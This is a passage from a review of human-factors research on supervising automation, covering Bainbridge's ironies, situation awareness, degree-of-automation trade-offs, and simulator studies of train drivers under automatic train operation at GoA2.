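Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel had already tested the conclusion more directly, finding that people detected a system's failures better when controlling it by hand than when monitoring automatic control. But Bainbridge also reported experiments in which automation sometimes helped. In one pair, overall performance was better with manual control when there was a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a much busier cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply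 when outside conditions were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, apparently because the autopilot left them free to think. Her premises therefore give good reason to expect trouble at takeover, but they do not show that a person with less automation would do better overall.

### Her remedies, and whether a train can simply stop

People often remember the paper only for its pessimism, though more than half of it is about what to do. Bainbridge proposed:

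- alarms for rare events that need a quick response, with further alarms to check the first ones, and some analysis so that the operator does not face a wall of flashing red lights
- automation that fails obviously and warns of unusual behaviour, because equipment that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can control it
- displays that show target values beside actual ones, with the main readings wired directly so that they survive a computer failure
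- decisions made by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, where a person must check them, even if this is less efficient
- a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that is impracticable
- training in general strategies, since nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of
- computers that advise, catch errors or take over some of the work when the operator has too much to do.

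She warned against making the computer fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. She also suspected that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, would need the most spending on training. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley calls a similar problem the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less able its supervisors are to take over.

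The simplest remedy is to avoid the takeover. Bainbridge wrote that the machine should stop the process automatically where stopping is simple and cheap. Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, must be stabilised instead, and the right response then depends on how much time is available. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. Faster failures require responses that the operator has practised until they are second nature. If the failure takes only seconds, the machine must respond reliably by itself, whatever that costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

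Trains meet her condition much better than aircraft do. A stationary train stays where it is, and ATP automatically stops a train that goes too fast or too far. For many failures, then, a person has to find out why the train stopped and get it going again, rather than rescue it while it is moving. This is difficult, but it allows time to understand the situation.

Stopping a train can create other problems. If a train is on fire in a tunnel, stopping may leave passengers in the smoke, so it is usually better to reach a station or the open air. On a long bridge, there may be nowhere for people to get out. Passengers on a packed train in hot weather may eventually force the doors and walk along the track, so that the controller has to stop other trains and cut the power. Every stop on a busy line also delays the trains behind. A railway can accept this when the danger is real, but not several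 times a day because of an oversensitive sensor.

Automatic stopping also works only for failures that the equipment detects. At GoA2 the driver is there to handle the others, and this changes which of Bainbridge's premises matter. The driver must notice the hazard and understand what it means, but applying the emergency brake takes almost no manual skill and little knowledge of how the train works. Skill and knowledge matter more afterwards, when the driver may have to continue by hand, perhaps at low speed with much of the equipment isolated, a kind of driving that automation has made rare.

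### Measuring what people know about a situation

Endsley's theory of situation awareness gives Bainbridge's "picture" a testable structure with three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A driver may see the speed and a familiar bridge going by (level 1) without realising that the train should already be braking (level 2) and will overrun the platform (level 3). Endsley adds in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (2000) that people's goals and their mental model of the system, or working idea of how it behaves, also direct where they look, so they do not simply work upwards from the readings.

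Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, to measure situation awareness. The researcher first works out what somebody doing the job needs to know, then freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment and blanks the displays. The participant answers questions about what was there, what it meant and what was about to happen. The researcher checks the answers against the simulator's record and scores each of these three levels of awareness separately. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an experiment in which each participant completed four trials. Two trials measured awareness, with three freezes at random moments, and the other two tested how people coped when the automation failed.

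SAGAT's questions have right and wrong answers, so its scores do not depend on how aware people feel. But it requires freezing the task, which is impossible with real trains, and it tests what people can remember with the screens off. A controller who does not memorise a train's number because they know where to find it will score badly on that question but may still work well. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) is part of research that looks for signs of awareness in the body, so that it can be measured without stopping the work.

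The phrase "out of the loop" has two meanings in this research. Natasha Merat and her colleagues, who study car drivers, call a driver who has stopped monitoring "out of the loop" and one who monitors without steering "on the loop". Kaber and Endsley use "out of the loop" for anyone without direct control, including someone who watches conscientiously. By their definition, a GoA2 driver is always out of the loop between stations, and the question is how much that matters if the driver keeps watching.

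### The Endsley and Kiris experiment

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris published an experiment on this question. They gave participants a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to reach a decision. The help came at five levels:

1. The participant decided alone.
2. The program recommended an option and the participant decided.
3. The program chose, but acted only with the participant's consent.
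4. The program chose and acted unless the participant vetoed it.
5. The program did everything.

Then the expert system failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured how long the participants took and used SAGAT questions to find out what they knew.

People who had been working with the program took longer to decide after the failure than people who had been deciding for themselves all along. The delay was longest after full automation and shorter at the levels that had kept people involved in the decisions. Participants' understanding of what the facts meant (level 2 awareness) fell in the same pattern, though those under automation still knew the basic facts of the situation (level 1).

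Endsley and Kiris considered whether the participants had stopped monitoring, through a vigilance decrement or complacency, or whether automation had changed the feedback they received. They also considered whether the participants had taken in the information passively, without working through it as they would have to if they were making the decision. The participants' perception was intact, which suggests that they had not simply stopped looking, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. Similarly, someone who has been driven to a place several times may struggle to drive there alone, because as a passenger they never had to choose the turnings.

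The experiment is good evidence that automation can slow a decision even when people keep watching the display. It is weaker evidence that lost understanding caused the delay, because the level of automation changed both awareness and decision time, and the first change may not have caused the second. The participants also had to choose among options in a navigation problem, which resembles a traffic controller's work more than an emergency stop. Endsley and Kaber later tested ten levels of automation instead of five in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

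Passively watching a system can also make people worse at perceiving what is happening. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes studies in which air traffic controllers passively watched traffic. The controllers were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft and slower to answer questions about the traffic, and they recalled less of it as it grew heavier. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that mind-wandering is part of the reason. In a flight simulator, pilots who did not have to interact with the automation were more likely to be thinking about something unrelated, although they could have used the spare time to plan ahead. It is still unclear whether people trust the machine first and then let their minds wander, or the other way round.

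Passive processing can also occur in work that involves no moving vehicle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects reports from programmers who now review code that AI agents write. The programmers describe becoming distant from the code and finding it hard to fix even simple problems in it. These are personal accounts, not measurements, but the job is very similar to that of a controller who approves a computer's plan.

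### Is situation awareness only a label?

In 1995, the psychologist John Flach raised the main objection to explaining errors by a loss of situation awareness, which is that the explanation is circular. A pilot is said to have done the wrong thing because of lost situation awareness, but the evidence for that loss is that the pilot did the wrong thing. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel broadened the criticism in 2004, calling both situation awareness and complacency folk models, which replace one unexplained term with another, fit almost any case and are nearly impossible to prove wrong.

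Accident statistics are open to this charge. Endsley reported that problems with situation awareness were a major cause of 88 per cent of the airline accidents involving human error that she reviewed. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reproduces her classification of accidents from the same period, and some entries do little more than restate the event. For a loss of control on landing, the first officer's entry gives the cause as a level 1 failure or omission. Unlike a simulation, these flights could not be paused to ask the crews what they knew. An analyst who knows that the aircraft crashed can always find something that the crew should have noticed.

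Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008, arguing that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance and that the two differ in ways the theory predicts. A supervisor of reliable automation may get perfect results while understanding very little, and the lack of understanding shows only when the automation fails. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that people can also make poor decisions with excellent awareness, so awareness can't simply mean deciding well. Endsley replied in 2015, largely arguing that critics had misread her. For instance, they took the three levels for a fixed sequence, when she had always allowed people's expectations to guide what they perceive.

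The replies succeed for experiments like the one with Kiris. SAGAT produced a score before anyone knew how the participant would cope with the failure, and the scores showed that people had the facts but lacked the understanding, which poor performance alone would not have shown. The replies are much weaker for accident reports, where "the driver lost situation awareness" adds nothing to "the driver did not brake" unless investigators have separate evidence of what the driver saw and believed, such as a radio call, a control movement or an interview.

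Bainbridge's argument does not depend on which side is right, because she made it without using the term. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves restate her ironies with approval in *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024). They criticize engineers for treating the variability of human performance as a defect to remove, when imperfect designs work only because people can adapt.

### Mode confusion

An operator can be alert, practised and looking at the display, and still misunderstand what the automation is doing. Many automated systems have several modes, and the same control or reading means different things in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the system is in one mode while it is in another.

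An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, probably after an error of this kind. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that interpreted the same digits as 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper. According to Gouraud and colleagues, the unit appeared on the selection button and not on the display. A crew checking the display would therefore have seen the digits they expected.

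A system can also change mode without its operators noticing. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were preoccupied with a cockpit light and did not realise that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude until it was too late to prevent a crash.

The 1995 crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, shows how long a mistaken belief can take to correct, although the belief was about a code rather than a mode. The crew entered "R" in the flight computer to select the Rozo beacon, which was marked R on their chart. In the computer's database, R meant a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards it. Endsley describes how the crew took more than a minute to notice that they were off course and several more to work out why. They turned back towards their route while still descending, with mountains in between. She calls this a loss of level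 2 awareness. The crew knew their altitude, but gave no sign of understanding how close they were to the ground.

Railway equipment also has modes. In ETCS's Full Supervision mode, the equipment enforces the limits of the line ahead. In On Sight mode, the line ahead may be occupied, so the driver has to be ready to stop short of anything in the way. In Staff Responsible mode, the equipment enforces little more than a general speed limit, and safe movement depends on the driver and the rules. A driver who carried on in On Sight or Staff Responsible mode as though Full Supervision still applied would be relying on protection that the equipment was not providing.

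With automatic driving, the driver must also know whether ATO is engaged. Suppose ATO drops out as the train is coasting towards a station. For some seconds the train moves just as it would have with ATO engaged, because it would have been coasting anyway. ATP will stop the train before a point it must not pass, but will not make it call at a platform. A clear tone and a change on the screen would do much to alert the driver, which is what Bainbridge meant by asking for automation that fails obviously. In one study, power plant operators avoided the higher levels of automation because they "don't know what it is doing".

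### How much time a driver has

Research on cars suggests that people can take the controls quickly but need longer to drive properly again. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, put 20 people in a driving simulator and had them answer trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself. The car alerted them to take over 5, 10 or 30 seconds before an event such as roadworks or a slow vehicle. After they took the controls, their driving took another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal. In an earlier test-track study that they cite, drivers responded to an urgent alert in a little over two seconds on average.

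For a train, these delays translate into distance. Take a train at 160 km/h, which is 44.4 metres per second, and suppose it can slow by 0.7 metres per second every second on level track. The braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

44.4² ÷ (2 × 0.7) ≈ 1,410 metres.

The stop takes about 63 seconds. Each second of delay before the brakes come on adds 44 metres, so five seconds add about 222 metres. Now put an obstacle exactly 1,410 metres ahead, where a train that brakes at once would just stop short of it:

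| Delay before braking | Total distance to stop | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,410 m | 0 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 1,500 m | 40 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 1,630 m | 63 km/h |
| 15 seconds | 2,080 m | 110 km/h |
| 25 seconds | 2,520 m | 142 km/h |

Five seconds is a short time for an operator to notice something, doubt it, recognise it and act, but a delay that long turns a safe stop into a collision at 63 km/h. The collision speed rises steeply with the delay because a train loses most of its speed near the end of its braking distance.

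The longer delays in the table probably overstate the problem for an emergency stop. Much of the 15 to 25 seconds that Schwarz and colleagues measured went on steadying a car's steering and speed, and a train driver does not steer. But their car always warned the driver when it needed help. They deliberately left out the case in which the automation gives no warning, which is the usual case for a GoA2 driver when a person is on the track. The delay then starts when the hazard comes into view, and nobody can predict how long a driver who expects an empty line will take to notice it.

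Fast reactions also help less at high speed than the table suggests, because drivers can seldom see 1,410 metres of track. If an obstacle comes into view at 500 metres, a driver who brakes instantly at 160 km/h still hits it at about 129 km/h, and one who takes five seconds to react hits it at about 143 km/h. Someone on the line would be unlikely to survive either impact. At 80 km/h the same train needs only about 350 metres to stop, so a driver who takes five seconds to react stops with some 35 metres to spare, and one who takes ten hits the obstacle at 37 km/h. The driver's alertness therefore makes the most difference on slower stretches and on the approach to stations, where there is room to stop.

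## Does more automation always make people worse at handling failures?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that the more a machine does, the worse people will be at taking over from it. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because with trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall". They expect a higher degree of automation to improve routine work and reduce workload, but also to leave people understanding less of what is happening and coping worse with a failure. Laboratory experiments, mostly with students, broadly support this, but professional crews in a nuclear power plant simulator did not follow the pattern. Researchers still disagree about why.

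### Eighteen experiments

Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the rule in 2014 with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team used rank orders instead.

Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation, counting both stages and levels, with manual work at zero. They then ranked the conditions by how well people performed, giving two conditions the same rank unless the difference was statistically significant.

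Kendall's tau is a statistic that measures how far two rankings agree. Here it depends on whether, in each pair of conditions, the more automated one also ranks higher on the result. Tau is 1 if it ranks higher in every pair, −1 if it ranks lower in every pair, and 0 if there is no trend. Suppose people do significantly better in the most automated of three conditions than in the other two, which tie. The rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on none, so with the usual correction for ties, tau is 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

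The averages came out as the rule predicts:

| Result | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the harm to failure handling and awareness is less certain. Performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments, showed practically no trend in three and improved in one. Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Tau shows only the direction of a trend, not its size, so −0.34 could mean that people took half a second longer to respond or that they did not respond at all.

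Onnasch and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. Six experiments had compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps to choose an action. Tau averaged 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure in these experiments. The team proposed that the critical boundary lies between analysis and choice, because people who choose their own actions keep a better grasp of the situation. For a traffic controller, that boundary would fall between automation that warns of a conflict and automation that recommends an order of trains.

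The figure of −0.90 is not decisive, because only two of the six experiments had measured performance after a failure, both with students. The team also found the boundary by searching the data afterwards rather than predicting it. The boundary is a reasonable hypothesis, but two experiments are too little evidence to base a railway's design on.

Onnasch and colleagues also doubted the common advice that a medium degree of automation is best. They found no point below which more automation was free of risk. But a worse response to failures can be acceptable if failures are rare. If automation saves one minute of delay per trip, and each failure causes 5,000 more minutes of delay than it would have with manual driving, automation reduces total delay as long as it fails less than once in 5,000 trips. It is much harder to weigh minutes saved against a failure that kills someone.

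### Choosing and carrying out

One of the 18 experiments suggests that which part of a task engineers automate can matter more than how much of it they automate. For *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and David Kaber had 30 students watch coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for those that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

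Endsley and Kaber split the work into monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. The person and the computer shared the monitoring at every level except the first and last. The other three functions varied:

| Level | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Person | Person | Both |
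| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

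While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated options together. Kaber and Endsley suspected that also generating options overloaded the students. Who selected the option made little difference to performance.

During a trial, the automation failed three times, and each time the students had to work by hand for a minute. They recovered better if they had still been taking part in implementation. They recovered worst after levels 3 and 8, in which they had been queuing boxes for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley thought these students were concentrating on future boxes and missed what was happening at the time. Level 2 therefore gave much of level 3's benefit during normal operation without the slow recovery.

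These results only partly fit the lumberjack effect. Recovery did not get steadily worse from level 1 to level 10, and the experiment's tau for recovery in the meta-analysis was almost exactly zero. Students also understood the state of the task better when the computer helped select options or selected them alone, the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris had found with their navigation task. At level 8, students had good understanding but recovered slowly, so understanding the situation is evidently not enough to ensure a quick recovery.

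### Nuclear crews in a simulator

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that results like these apply to professionals. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that 14 of the 18 experiments had used only students. One of the other four had military personnel doing a task outside their expertise. More automation improved routine performance in one of these four experiments, worsened it in another and made no difference in two.

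This is a fair objection to applying the meta-analysis directly to a control room or a cab. But only one of the four studies measured manual performance after a failure, so they provide very little evidence on whether professionals are immune to the problem. In that experiment, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman gave air traffic controllers an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

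Jamieson and Skraaning also questioned whether a complex workplace has a degree of automation at all. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they described going back to six nuclear simulator scenarios from 1998, which experts had classified as having high or low automation. They tried to check the labels using the number of automatic devices at work and how long each ran, but could justify almost any classification depending on the formula. Similarly, some airlines defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots, then dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other aids on and off in many combinations.

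Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, drew their main evidence from an experiment with eight licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. Each crew followed operating procedures at four degrees of automation, with software doing from none to most of the work. While the crew was testing the system that relieves pressure in the plant, one valve stuck open. Later, a wider disturbance and an automatic reactor shutdown brought the same system back into use. Each time, the crew had to close another valve to stop the plant from losing coolant.

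More automation did not significantly affect how well or how quickly the crews handled the failure, or how heavy they found the workload. Their situation awareness improved as automation increased, contrary to the prediction. But with more automation, the operators also reported more difficulty staying in the loop and poorer cooperation with the software.

In an earlier experiment in a French simulator, automated procedures sped up routine work but had no detectable effect on failure handling, awareness or workload. Most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone instead of in crews. In a third study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Observers identified 17 occasions when operators had probably fallen out of the loop. After further analysis, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance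 had not occurred.

### The dispute over the valve

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; DOA stands for degree of automation) that the 2020 study had tested something else. Their most interesting objection is that the valve failed but the software did not. Software that keeps working might well help people deal with a broken valve. A proper test would have made the software skip a step or give bad advice.

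They had four other objections. The awareness questionnaire asked operators which plant readings were important, not what those readings were, so a well-trained operator could score highly without knowing whether a valve was open. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a real difference. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off. The operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.

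In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios, which raised the statistical power to 94 per cent, and still found no significant effect on response time or performance. This largely answers the complaint about sample size. The objection to the questionnaire is harder to dismiss, and the claim that awareness improved is the weakest part of their case.

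In 2024 Endsley supported most of the criticisms but not the one about the valve, because many real failures begin in the equipment that automation depends on. She added that crews who had seen one stuck valve would expect another, and that following a checklist leaves people less exposed to the problem than continuous control does. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions, that the crews had several problems to handle at once, and that some crews never found the right solution. Endsley also argued that automation makes trouble more likely rather than certain, so a few negative results do not refute the effect. That is true, but designers can use a rule with exceptions only if they know when to expect the exceptions.

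The dispute led to a wider debate about what counts as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), by Skraaning and Jamieson, argues that researchers have defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly. In most experiments the automation stops or makes an unexplained mistake, but in several air accidents it worked as designed and acted on a false sensor reading. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* goes further and proposes studying how a whole system of people and machines responds. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated cars and found only two that had tested systemic failures of this kind.

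Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) compared workload at two levels of automation in a simulated nuclear emergency. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, conducted a meta-analysis of studies on cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises, much like GoA2. They did so because some earlier studies had found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, while others had not.

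### What could explain both results

Expertise is the obvious difference between the students and the nuclear crews. A licensed operator knows how a plant behaves without the software, while a student may know the task only through the automation. But expertise cannot be the whole explanation, since experienced pilots have crashed aircraft after losing track of what the automation was doing. Any protection expertise gives may also fade when staff who once did the work by hand retire, as Bainbridge feared.

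The type of failure probably matters more. In the nuclear simulator, the stuck valve stopped the software from going on to the next step, so the crew had a strong hint that something was wrong. Operators get no such hint from a silent failure, such as ATO dropping out while the train coasts.

A good display can make a silent failure visible. Endsley suggested that the nuclear software may have shown its workings clearly enough to keep the crews informed. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that better displays weakened the trade-off, but they had too few experiments to rule out such an effect.

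The crews also stayed busy following procedures, looking for faults and talking to one another, even when the software did much of the routine work. Kaber and Endsley's students likewise recovered better when they had taken part in the implementation. When automation frees people's attention, the effect depends on how they use it. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of research on cars, found that drivers who used the freed time for other tasks had worse situation awareness than in manual driving. In railway signalling, *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) found that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

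### What this means for GoA2

If the lumberjack effect applies to train drivers, GoA2 drivers should handle failures of ATO itself worse than GoA1 drivers do. ATO chooses and controls the train's speed, which puts it well past the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues proposed. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over is a serious concern. Drivers could, for example, make some station stops by hand. If ATP is still working, a late reaction to an ATO fault is more likely to cause a missed platform than a collision.

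We cannot directly predict from this effect how well a driver would respond to a person on the track, because the driver still looks out for obstacles. Automating speed control could free the driver to pay more attention to the line ahead, or leave them with so little to do that their mind wanders. The results from the students and nuclear crews cannot show which is more likely.

Jamieson and Skraaning's results do not show that GoA2 is safe either. Their crews worked together on a demanding task, whereas a GoA2 driver between stations is usually alone and has nothing to operate. If they are right, a railway cannot work out the risk from the grade number. It would have to test qualified drivers in a realistic simulator with the failures that ATO is likely to produce, including silent ones.

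The human role may not get steadily worse as the grade of automation rises. Brandenburger, writing for the European Union Agency for Railways, reports early results in which people supporting GoA3 and GoA4 trains had a more balanced workload and less fatigue than GoA2 drivers, and perhaps reacted faster. However, they had a different job, which was to respond when the automation signalled a need for help instead of watching the whole journey.

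## What happens to train drivers who supervise automatic driving?

Since the 1990s, researchers have used simulated train cabs to test how people respond when something goes wrong while a machine is driving. The problems they found are milder than Bainbridge's argument would suggest. With an autopilot on, people noticed faults on the instrument panel about as well as when they drove by hand, and they knew more about the state of their motors and bearings. But in some experiments they responded later to hazards on the track, which are the main reason for keeping a driver in the cab at GoA2.

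### Two American experiments

In the mid-1990s the US Federal Railroad Administration, expecting high-speed trains, paid for two simulator experiments by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The reports came out only in 2005. *Human Factors Phase III* (Lanzilotta and Sheridan, 2005) describes the first experiment, in which 12 students trained for six hours and then took part in three test sessions of three hours each.

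The simulated train shuttled between two stations 50 km apart. In one session, each student drove by hand. In another, they had partial automation: cruise control and a device that stopped the train at the right spot in the station. In a third, an autopilot drove the whole journey, as ATO does at GoA2.

Brake pressure could leak away, which made a gauge fall slowly. One of the four motors could lose its current. A car could also get stuck on a level crossing ahead. Each student faced each event six times in the nine hours, so each event occurred 24 times under each kind of control. The table gives the average response time in seconds, with the slowest response in brackets.

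| Event | Driving by hand | Partial automation | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pressure falling | 22.8 (62) | 32.7 (119) | 22.0 (78) |
| Motor without current | 11.4 (79) | 20.1 (123) | 12.7 (39) |
| Car on the crossing | 4.1 (15) | 4.1 (15) | 5.1 (17) |

The autopilot made little difference to average response times. Students took about a second longer to brake for the car, but this was not significant. The clearest result was that response times to the two equipment faults varied far more under partial automation. Some students caught the fault in seconds and others took two minutes.

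Lanzilotta and Sheridan report that this difference in spread was significant at the 1 per cent level, but the evidence is weaker than that. Their test assumes that the data follow a bell curve, and these response times do not, because a few very slow responses account for much of the spread. The test also treats the 24 responses as independent, although they came from only 12 people.

Lanzilotta and Sheridan think the cruise control drew students' eyes away from the gauges and out of the window, since students still had to spot the places where the speed limit changed. If so, students using it should have noticed the stuck car sooner, but they did not. Lanzilotta and Sheridan answer that everyone saw the car as the gravest danger and watched for it however they were driving. The crossings were also at fixed, known places, so students could prepare for them, whereas a trespasser can turn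 up anywhere.

Nine of the 12 students said they were most aware of the situation when driving by hand, and nine said they were least aware with the autopilot. Six preferred the autopilot anyway, while three preferred driving by hand. Even driving by hand bored them, and one joked about naming the objects beside the track.

The second experiment tested awareness directly instead of asking people how aware they felt. Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer (2005), in *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention*, analysed results from 12 people, again mostly MIT students. After three hours of training, each made three 45-minute round trips, one by hand, one with cruise control and one with an autopilot. On average, one motor lost its current and one bearing overheated per trip. The motor fault corrected itself after 12 seconds and the bearing fault after 20, so participants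 who were slow to look missed them.

| | Autopilot | Driving by hand | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected, out of 27 | 22 | 21 | 18 |
| False alarms | 6 | 2 | 3 |

None of the differences in detection was significant, but the experiment was too small to settle whether the autopilot affects detection. If each fault is treated as an independent trial, the data are consistent with the autopilot lowering detection by as much as 18 percentage points or raising it by as much as 25. The result does rule out a collapse in monitoring, at least over 45 minutes.

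Across all three kinds of control combined, the number of faults detected fell slightly during the trip, from 22 in the first 15 minutes to 20 in the next 15 and 19 in the last 15. False alarms went from five to six to none. In signal detection terms, sensitivity barely changed while the criterion shifted, so people became less willing to report a fault but no worse at recognising one. This agrees with much of the laboratory research on vigilance. But the size of the shift means little, because the index of caution that Marinakos and colleagues used reaches its maximum whenever there are no false alarms.

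### Why an autopilot can help with gauges and hurt with the track

Most trips included a car stuck on a level crossing, where the speed limit was 100 km/h. The car was visible from about 500 metres away. All participants braked hard at first, then decided whether to use the emergency brake as well. They stopped farther from the car when they had been driving by hand than under either kind of automation.

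The distances varied a great deal. One participant stopped 95 metres short of the car when driving by hand but only about 4 metres short with the autopilot or the cruise control. Another stopped slightly farther away with the cruise control than by hand. Marinakos and colleagues report both differences from manual driving as significant at the 5 per cent level, but this holds only for a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that automation can't improve the result. Neither difference would be significant in a two-sided test, though one would miss the threshold only narrowly.

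The team tested what participants knew using SAGAT, which involves freezing the simulator and blanking the screens. With the autopilot on, participants gave the best answers about bearing temperature, motor current and the train's position, and the worst about its speed. One explained that the autopilot left time for "systematically checking all the information". Someone who no longer has to control the speed can give more attention to the other gauges, where the equipment faults appeared.

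A gauge fault is also easy to deal with once spotted. Participants pressed a reset key, after cutting the power if a motor had failed, and did not need to know the train's speed. To stop for a car, they had to judge speed and distance, choose how hard to brake and take hold of the controls. Marinakos and colleagues think that participants using automation saw the car as early as the other participants, then lost time working out how fast they were going. One participant described having to "jump from passively driving to actively driving".

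This explanation fits the autopilot well but is incomplete for the cruise control. People using the cruise control knew their speed best, because setting it with the function keys was awkward and they kept checking that it had worked. They still stopped closer to the car than when they drove by hand. Taking their hands off the controls may have mattered more than losing track of the speed. People driving by hand may also have slowed before a crossing as a precaution, while the automation held the train at the limit. The slower trains would then have stopped sooner even if their drivers reacted no faster.

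The payments also make the results harder to interpret. Participants earned a dollar for each correct answer when the simulator froze, the same bonus as for avoiding a collision, so they had an unusually strong reason to memorise bearing temperatures. They also lost a few cents for using the emergency brake, even to avoid a collision. A railway that told its drivers to use the emergency brake at once, without first working out whether they needed it, might remove part of the delay.

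Most people said the autopilot was the least work (83 per cent) but also the most stressful (75 per cent). Two-thirds preferred to drive by hand.

If the pattern is real, it is a problem for GoA2. Modern trains monitor much of their own equipment and show faults on a diagnostic screen, so closer attention to gauges is less useful than it was in the simulator, but drivers still have to watch for hazards outside.

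Neither American experiment made the autopilot fail. Equipment broke and cars got stuck, but the automatic driving always worked until the participant took over. The experiments therefore did not test the most direct prediction of the lumberjack effect, that people will cope badly when the automation they have been watching goes wrong.

### A hazard after an hour

Spring, McIntosh and colleagues (2012), in *Level of automation*, tested whether the time spent watching makes a difference. They trained 40 students to drive a simulated passenger train on an intercity route and divided them into four groups. One group drove by hand, and another did so with signals displayed in the cab. A third had the cab signals plus equipment that intervened when the train went too fast. The last group had an autopilot.

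Each student faced a signal failure within the first ten minutes and another after more than an hour. Spring and colleagues measured how far away the train was when the student began emergency braking.

On average, the autopilot group did worst. The group with cab signals and overspeed protection, whose equipment was closest to ordinary GoA1, did about as well as the group with no aids, so equipment that only guards the driver, as ATP does, does not seem to have harmed the students' performance. Students with cab signals alone tended to do better than both of these groups. Only the autopilot group tended to do worse after an hour than at the start. These last two results were only trends, but they suggest that the harm comes with automatic driving and does not build up gradually as a railway adds equipment.

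All three experiments point the same way on hazards outside the cab, if we count the extra second in Lanzilotta and Sheridan's results, which was not statistically significant. A train at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in that second. The agreement is some evidence for an effect that no single experiment establishes well, but all three relied mainly on students who had only just learned to drive a train.

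### Professional drivers with too little to do

In *Automation in Railway Operations*, Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues tested 29 professional train drivers, who had about 12 years' experience on average, in a simulator built from a real cab at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The route had two high-speed stretches with ETCS, where trains could reach 280 km/h, and a slower rural stretch between them. On the ETCS stretches, 14 drivers controlled the speed by hand and 15 supervised ATO.

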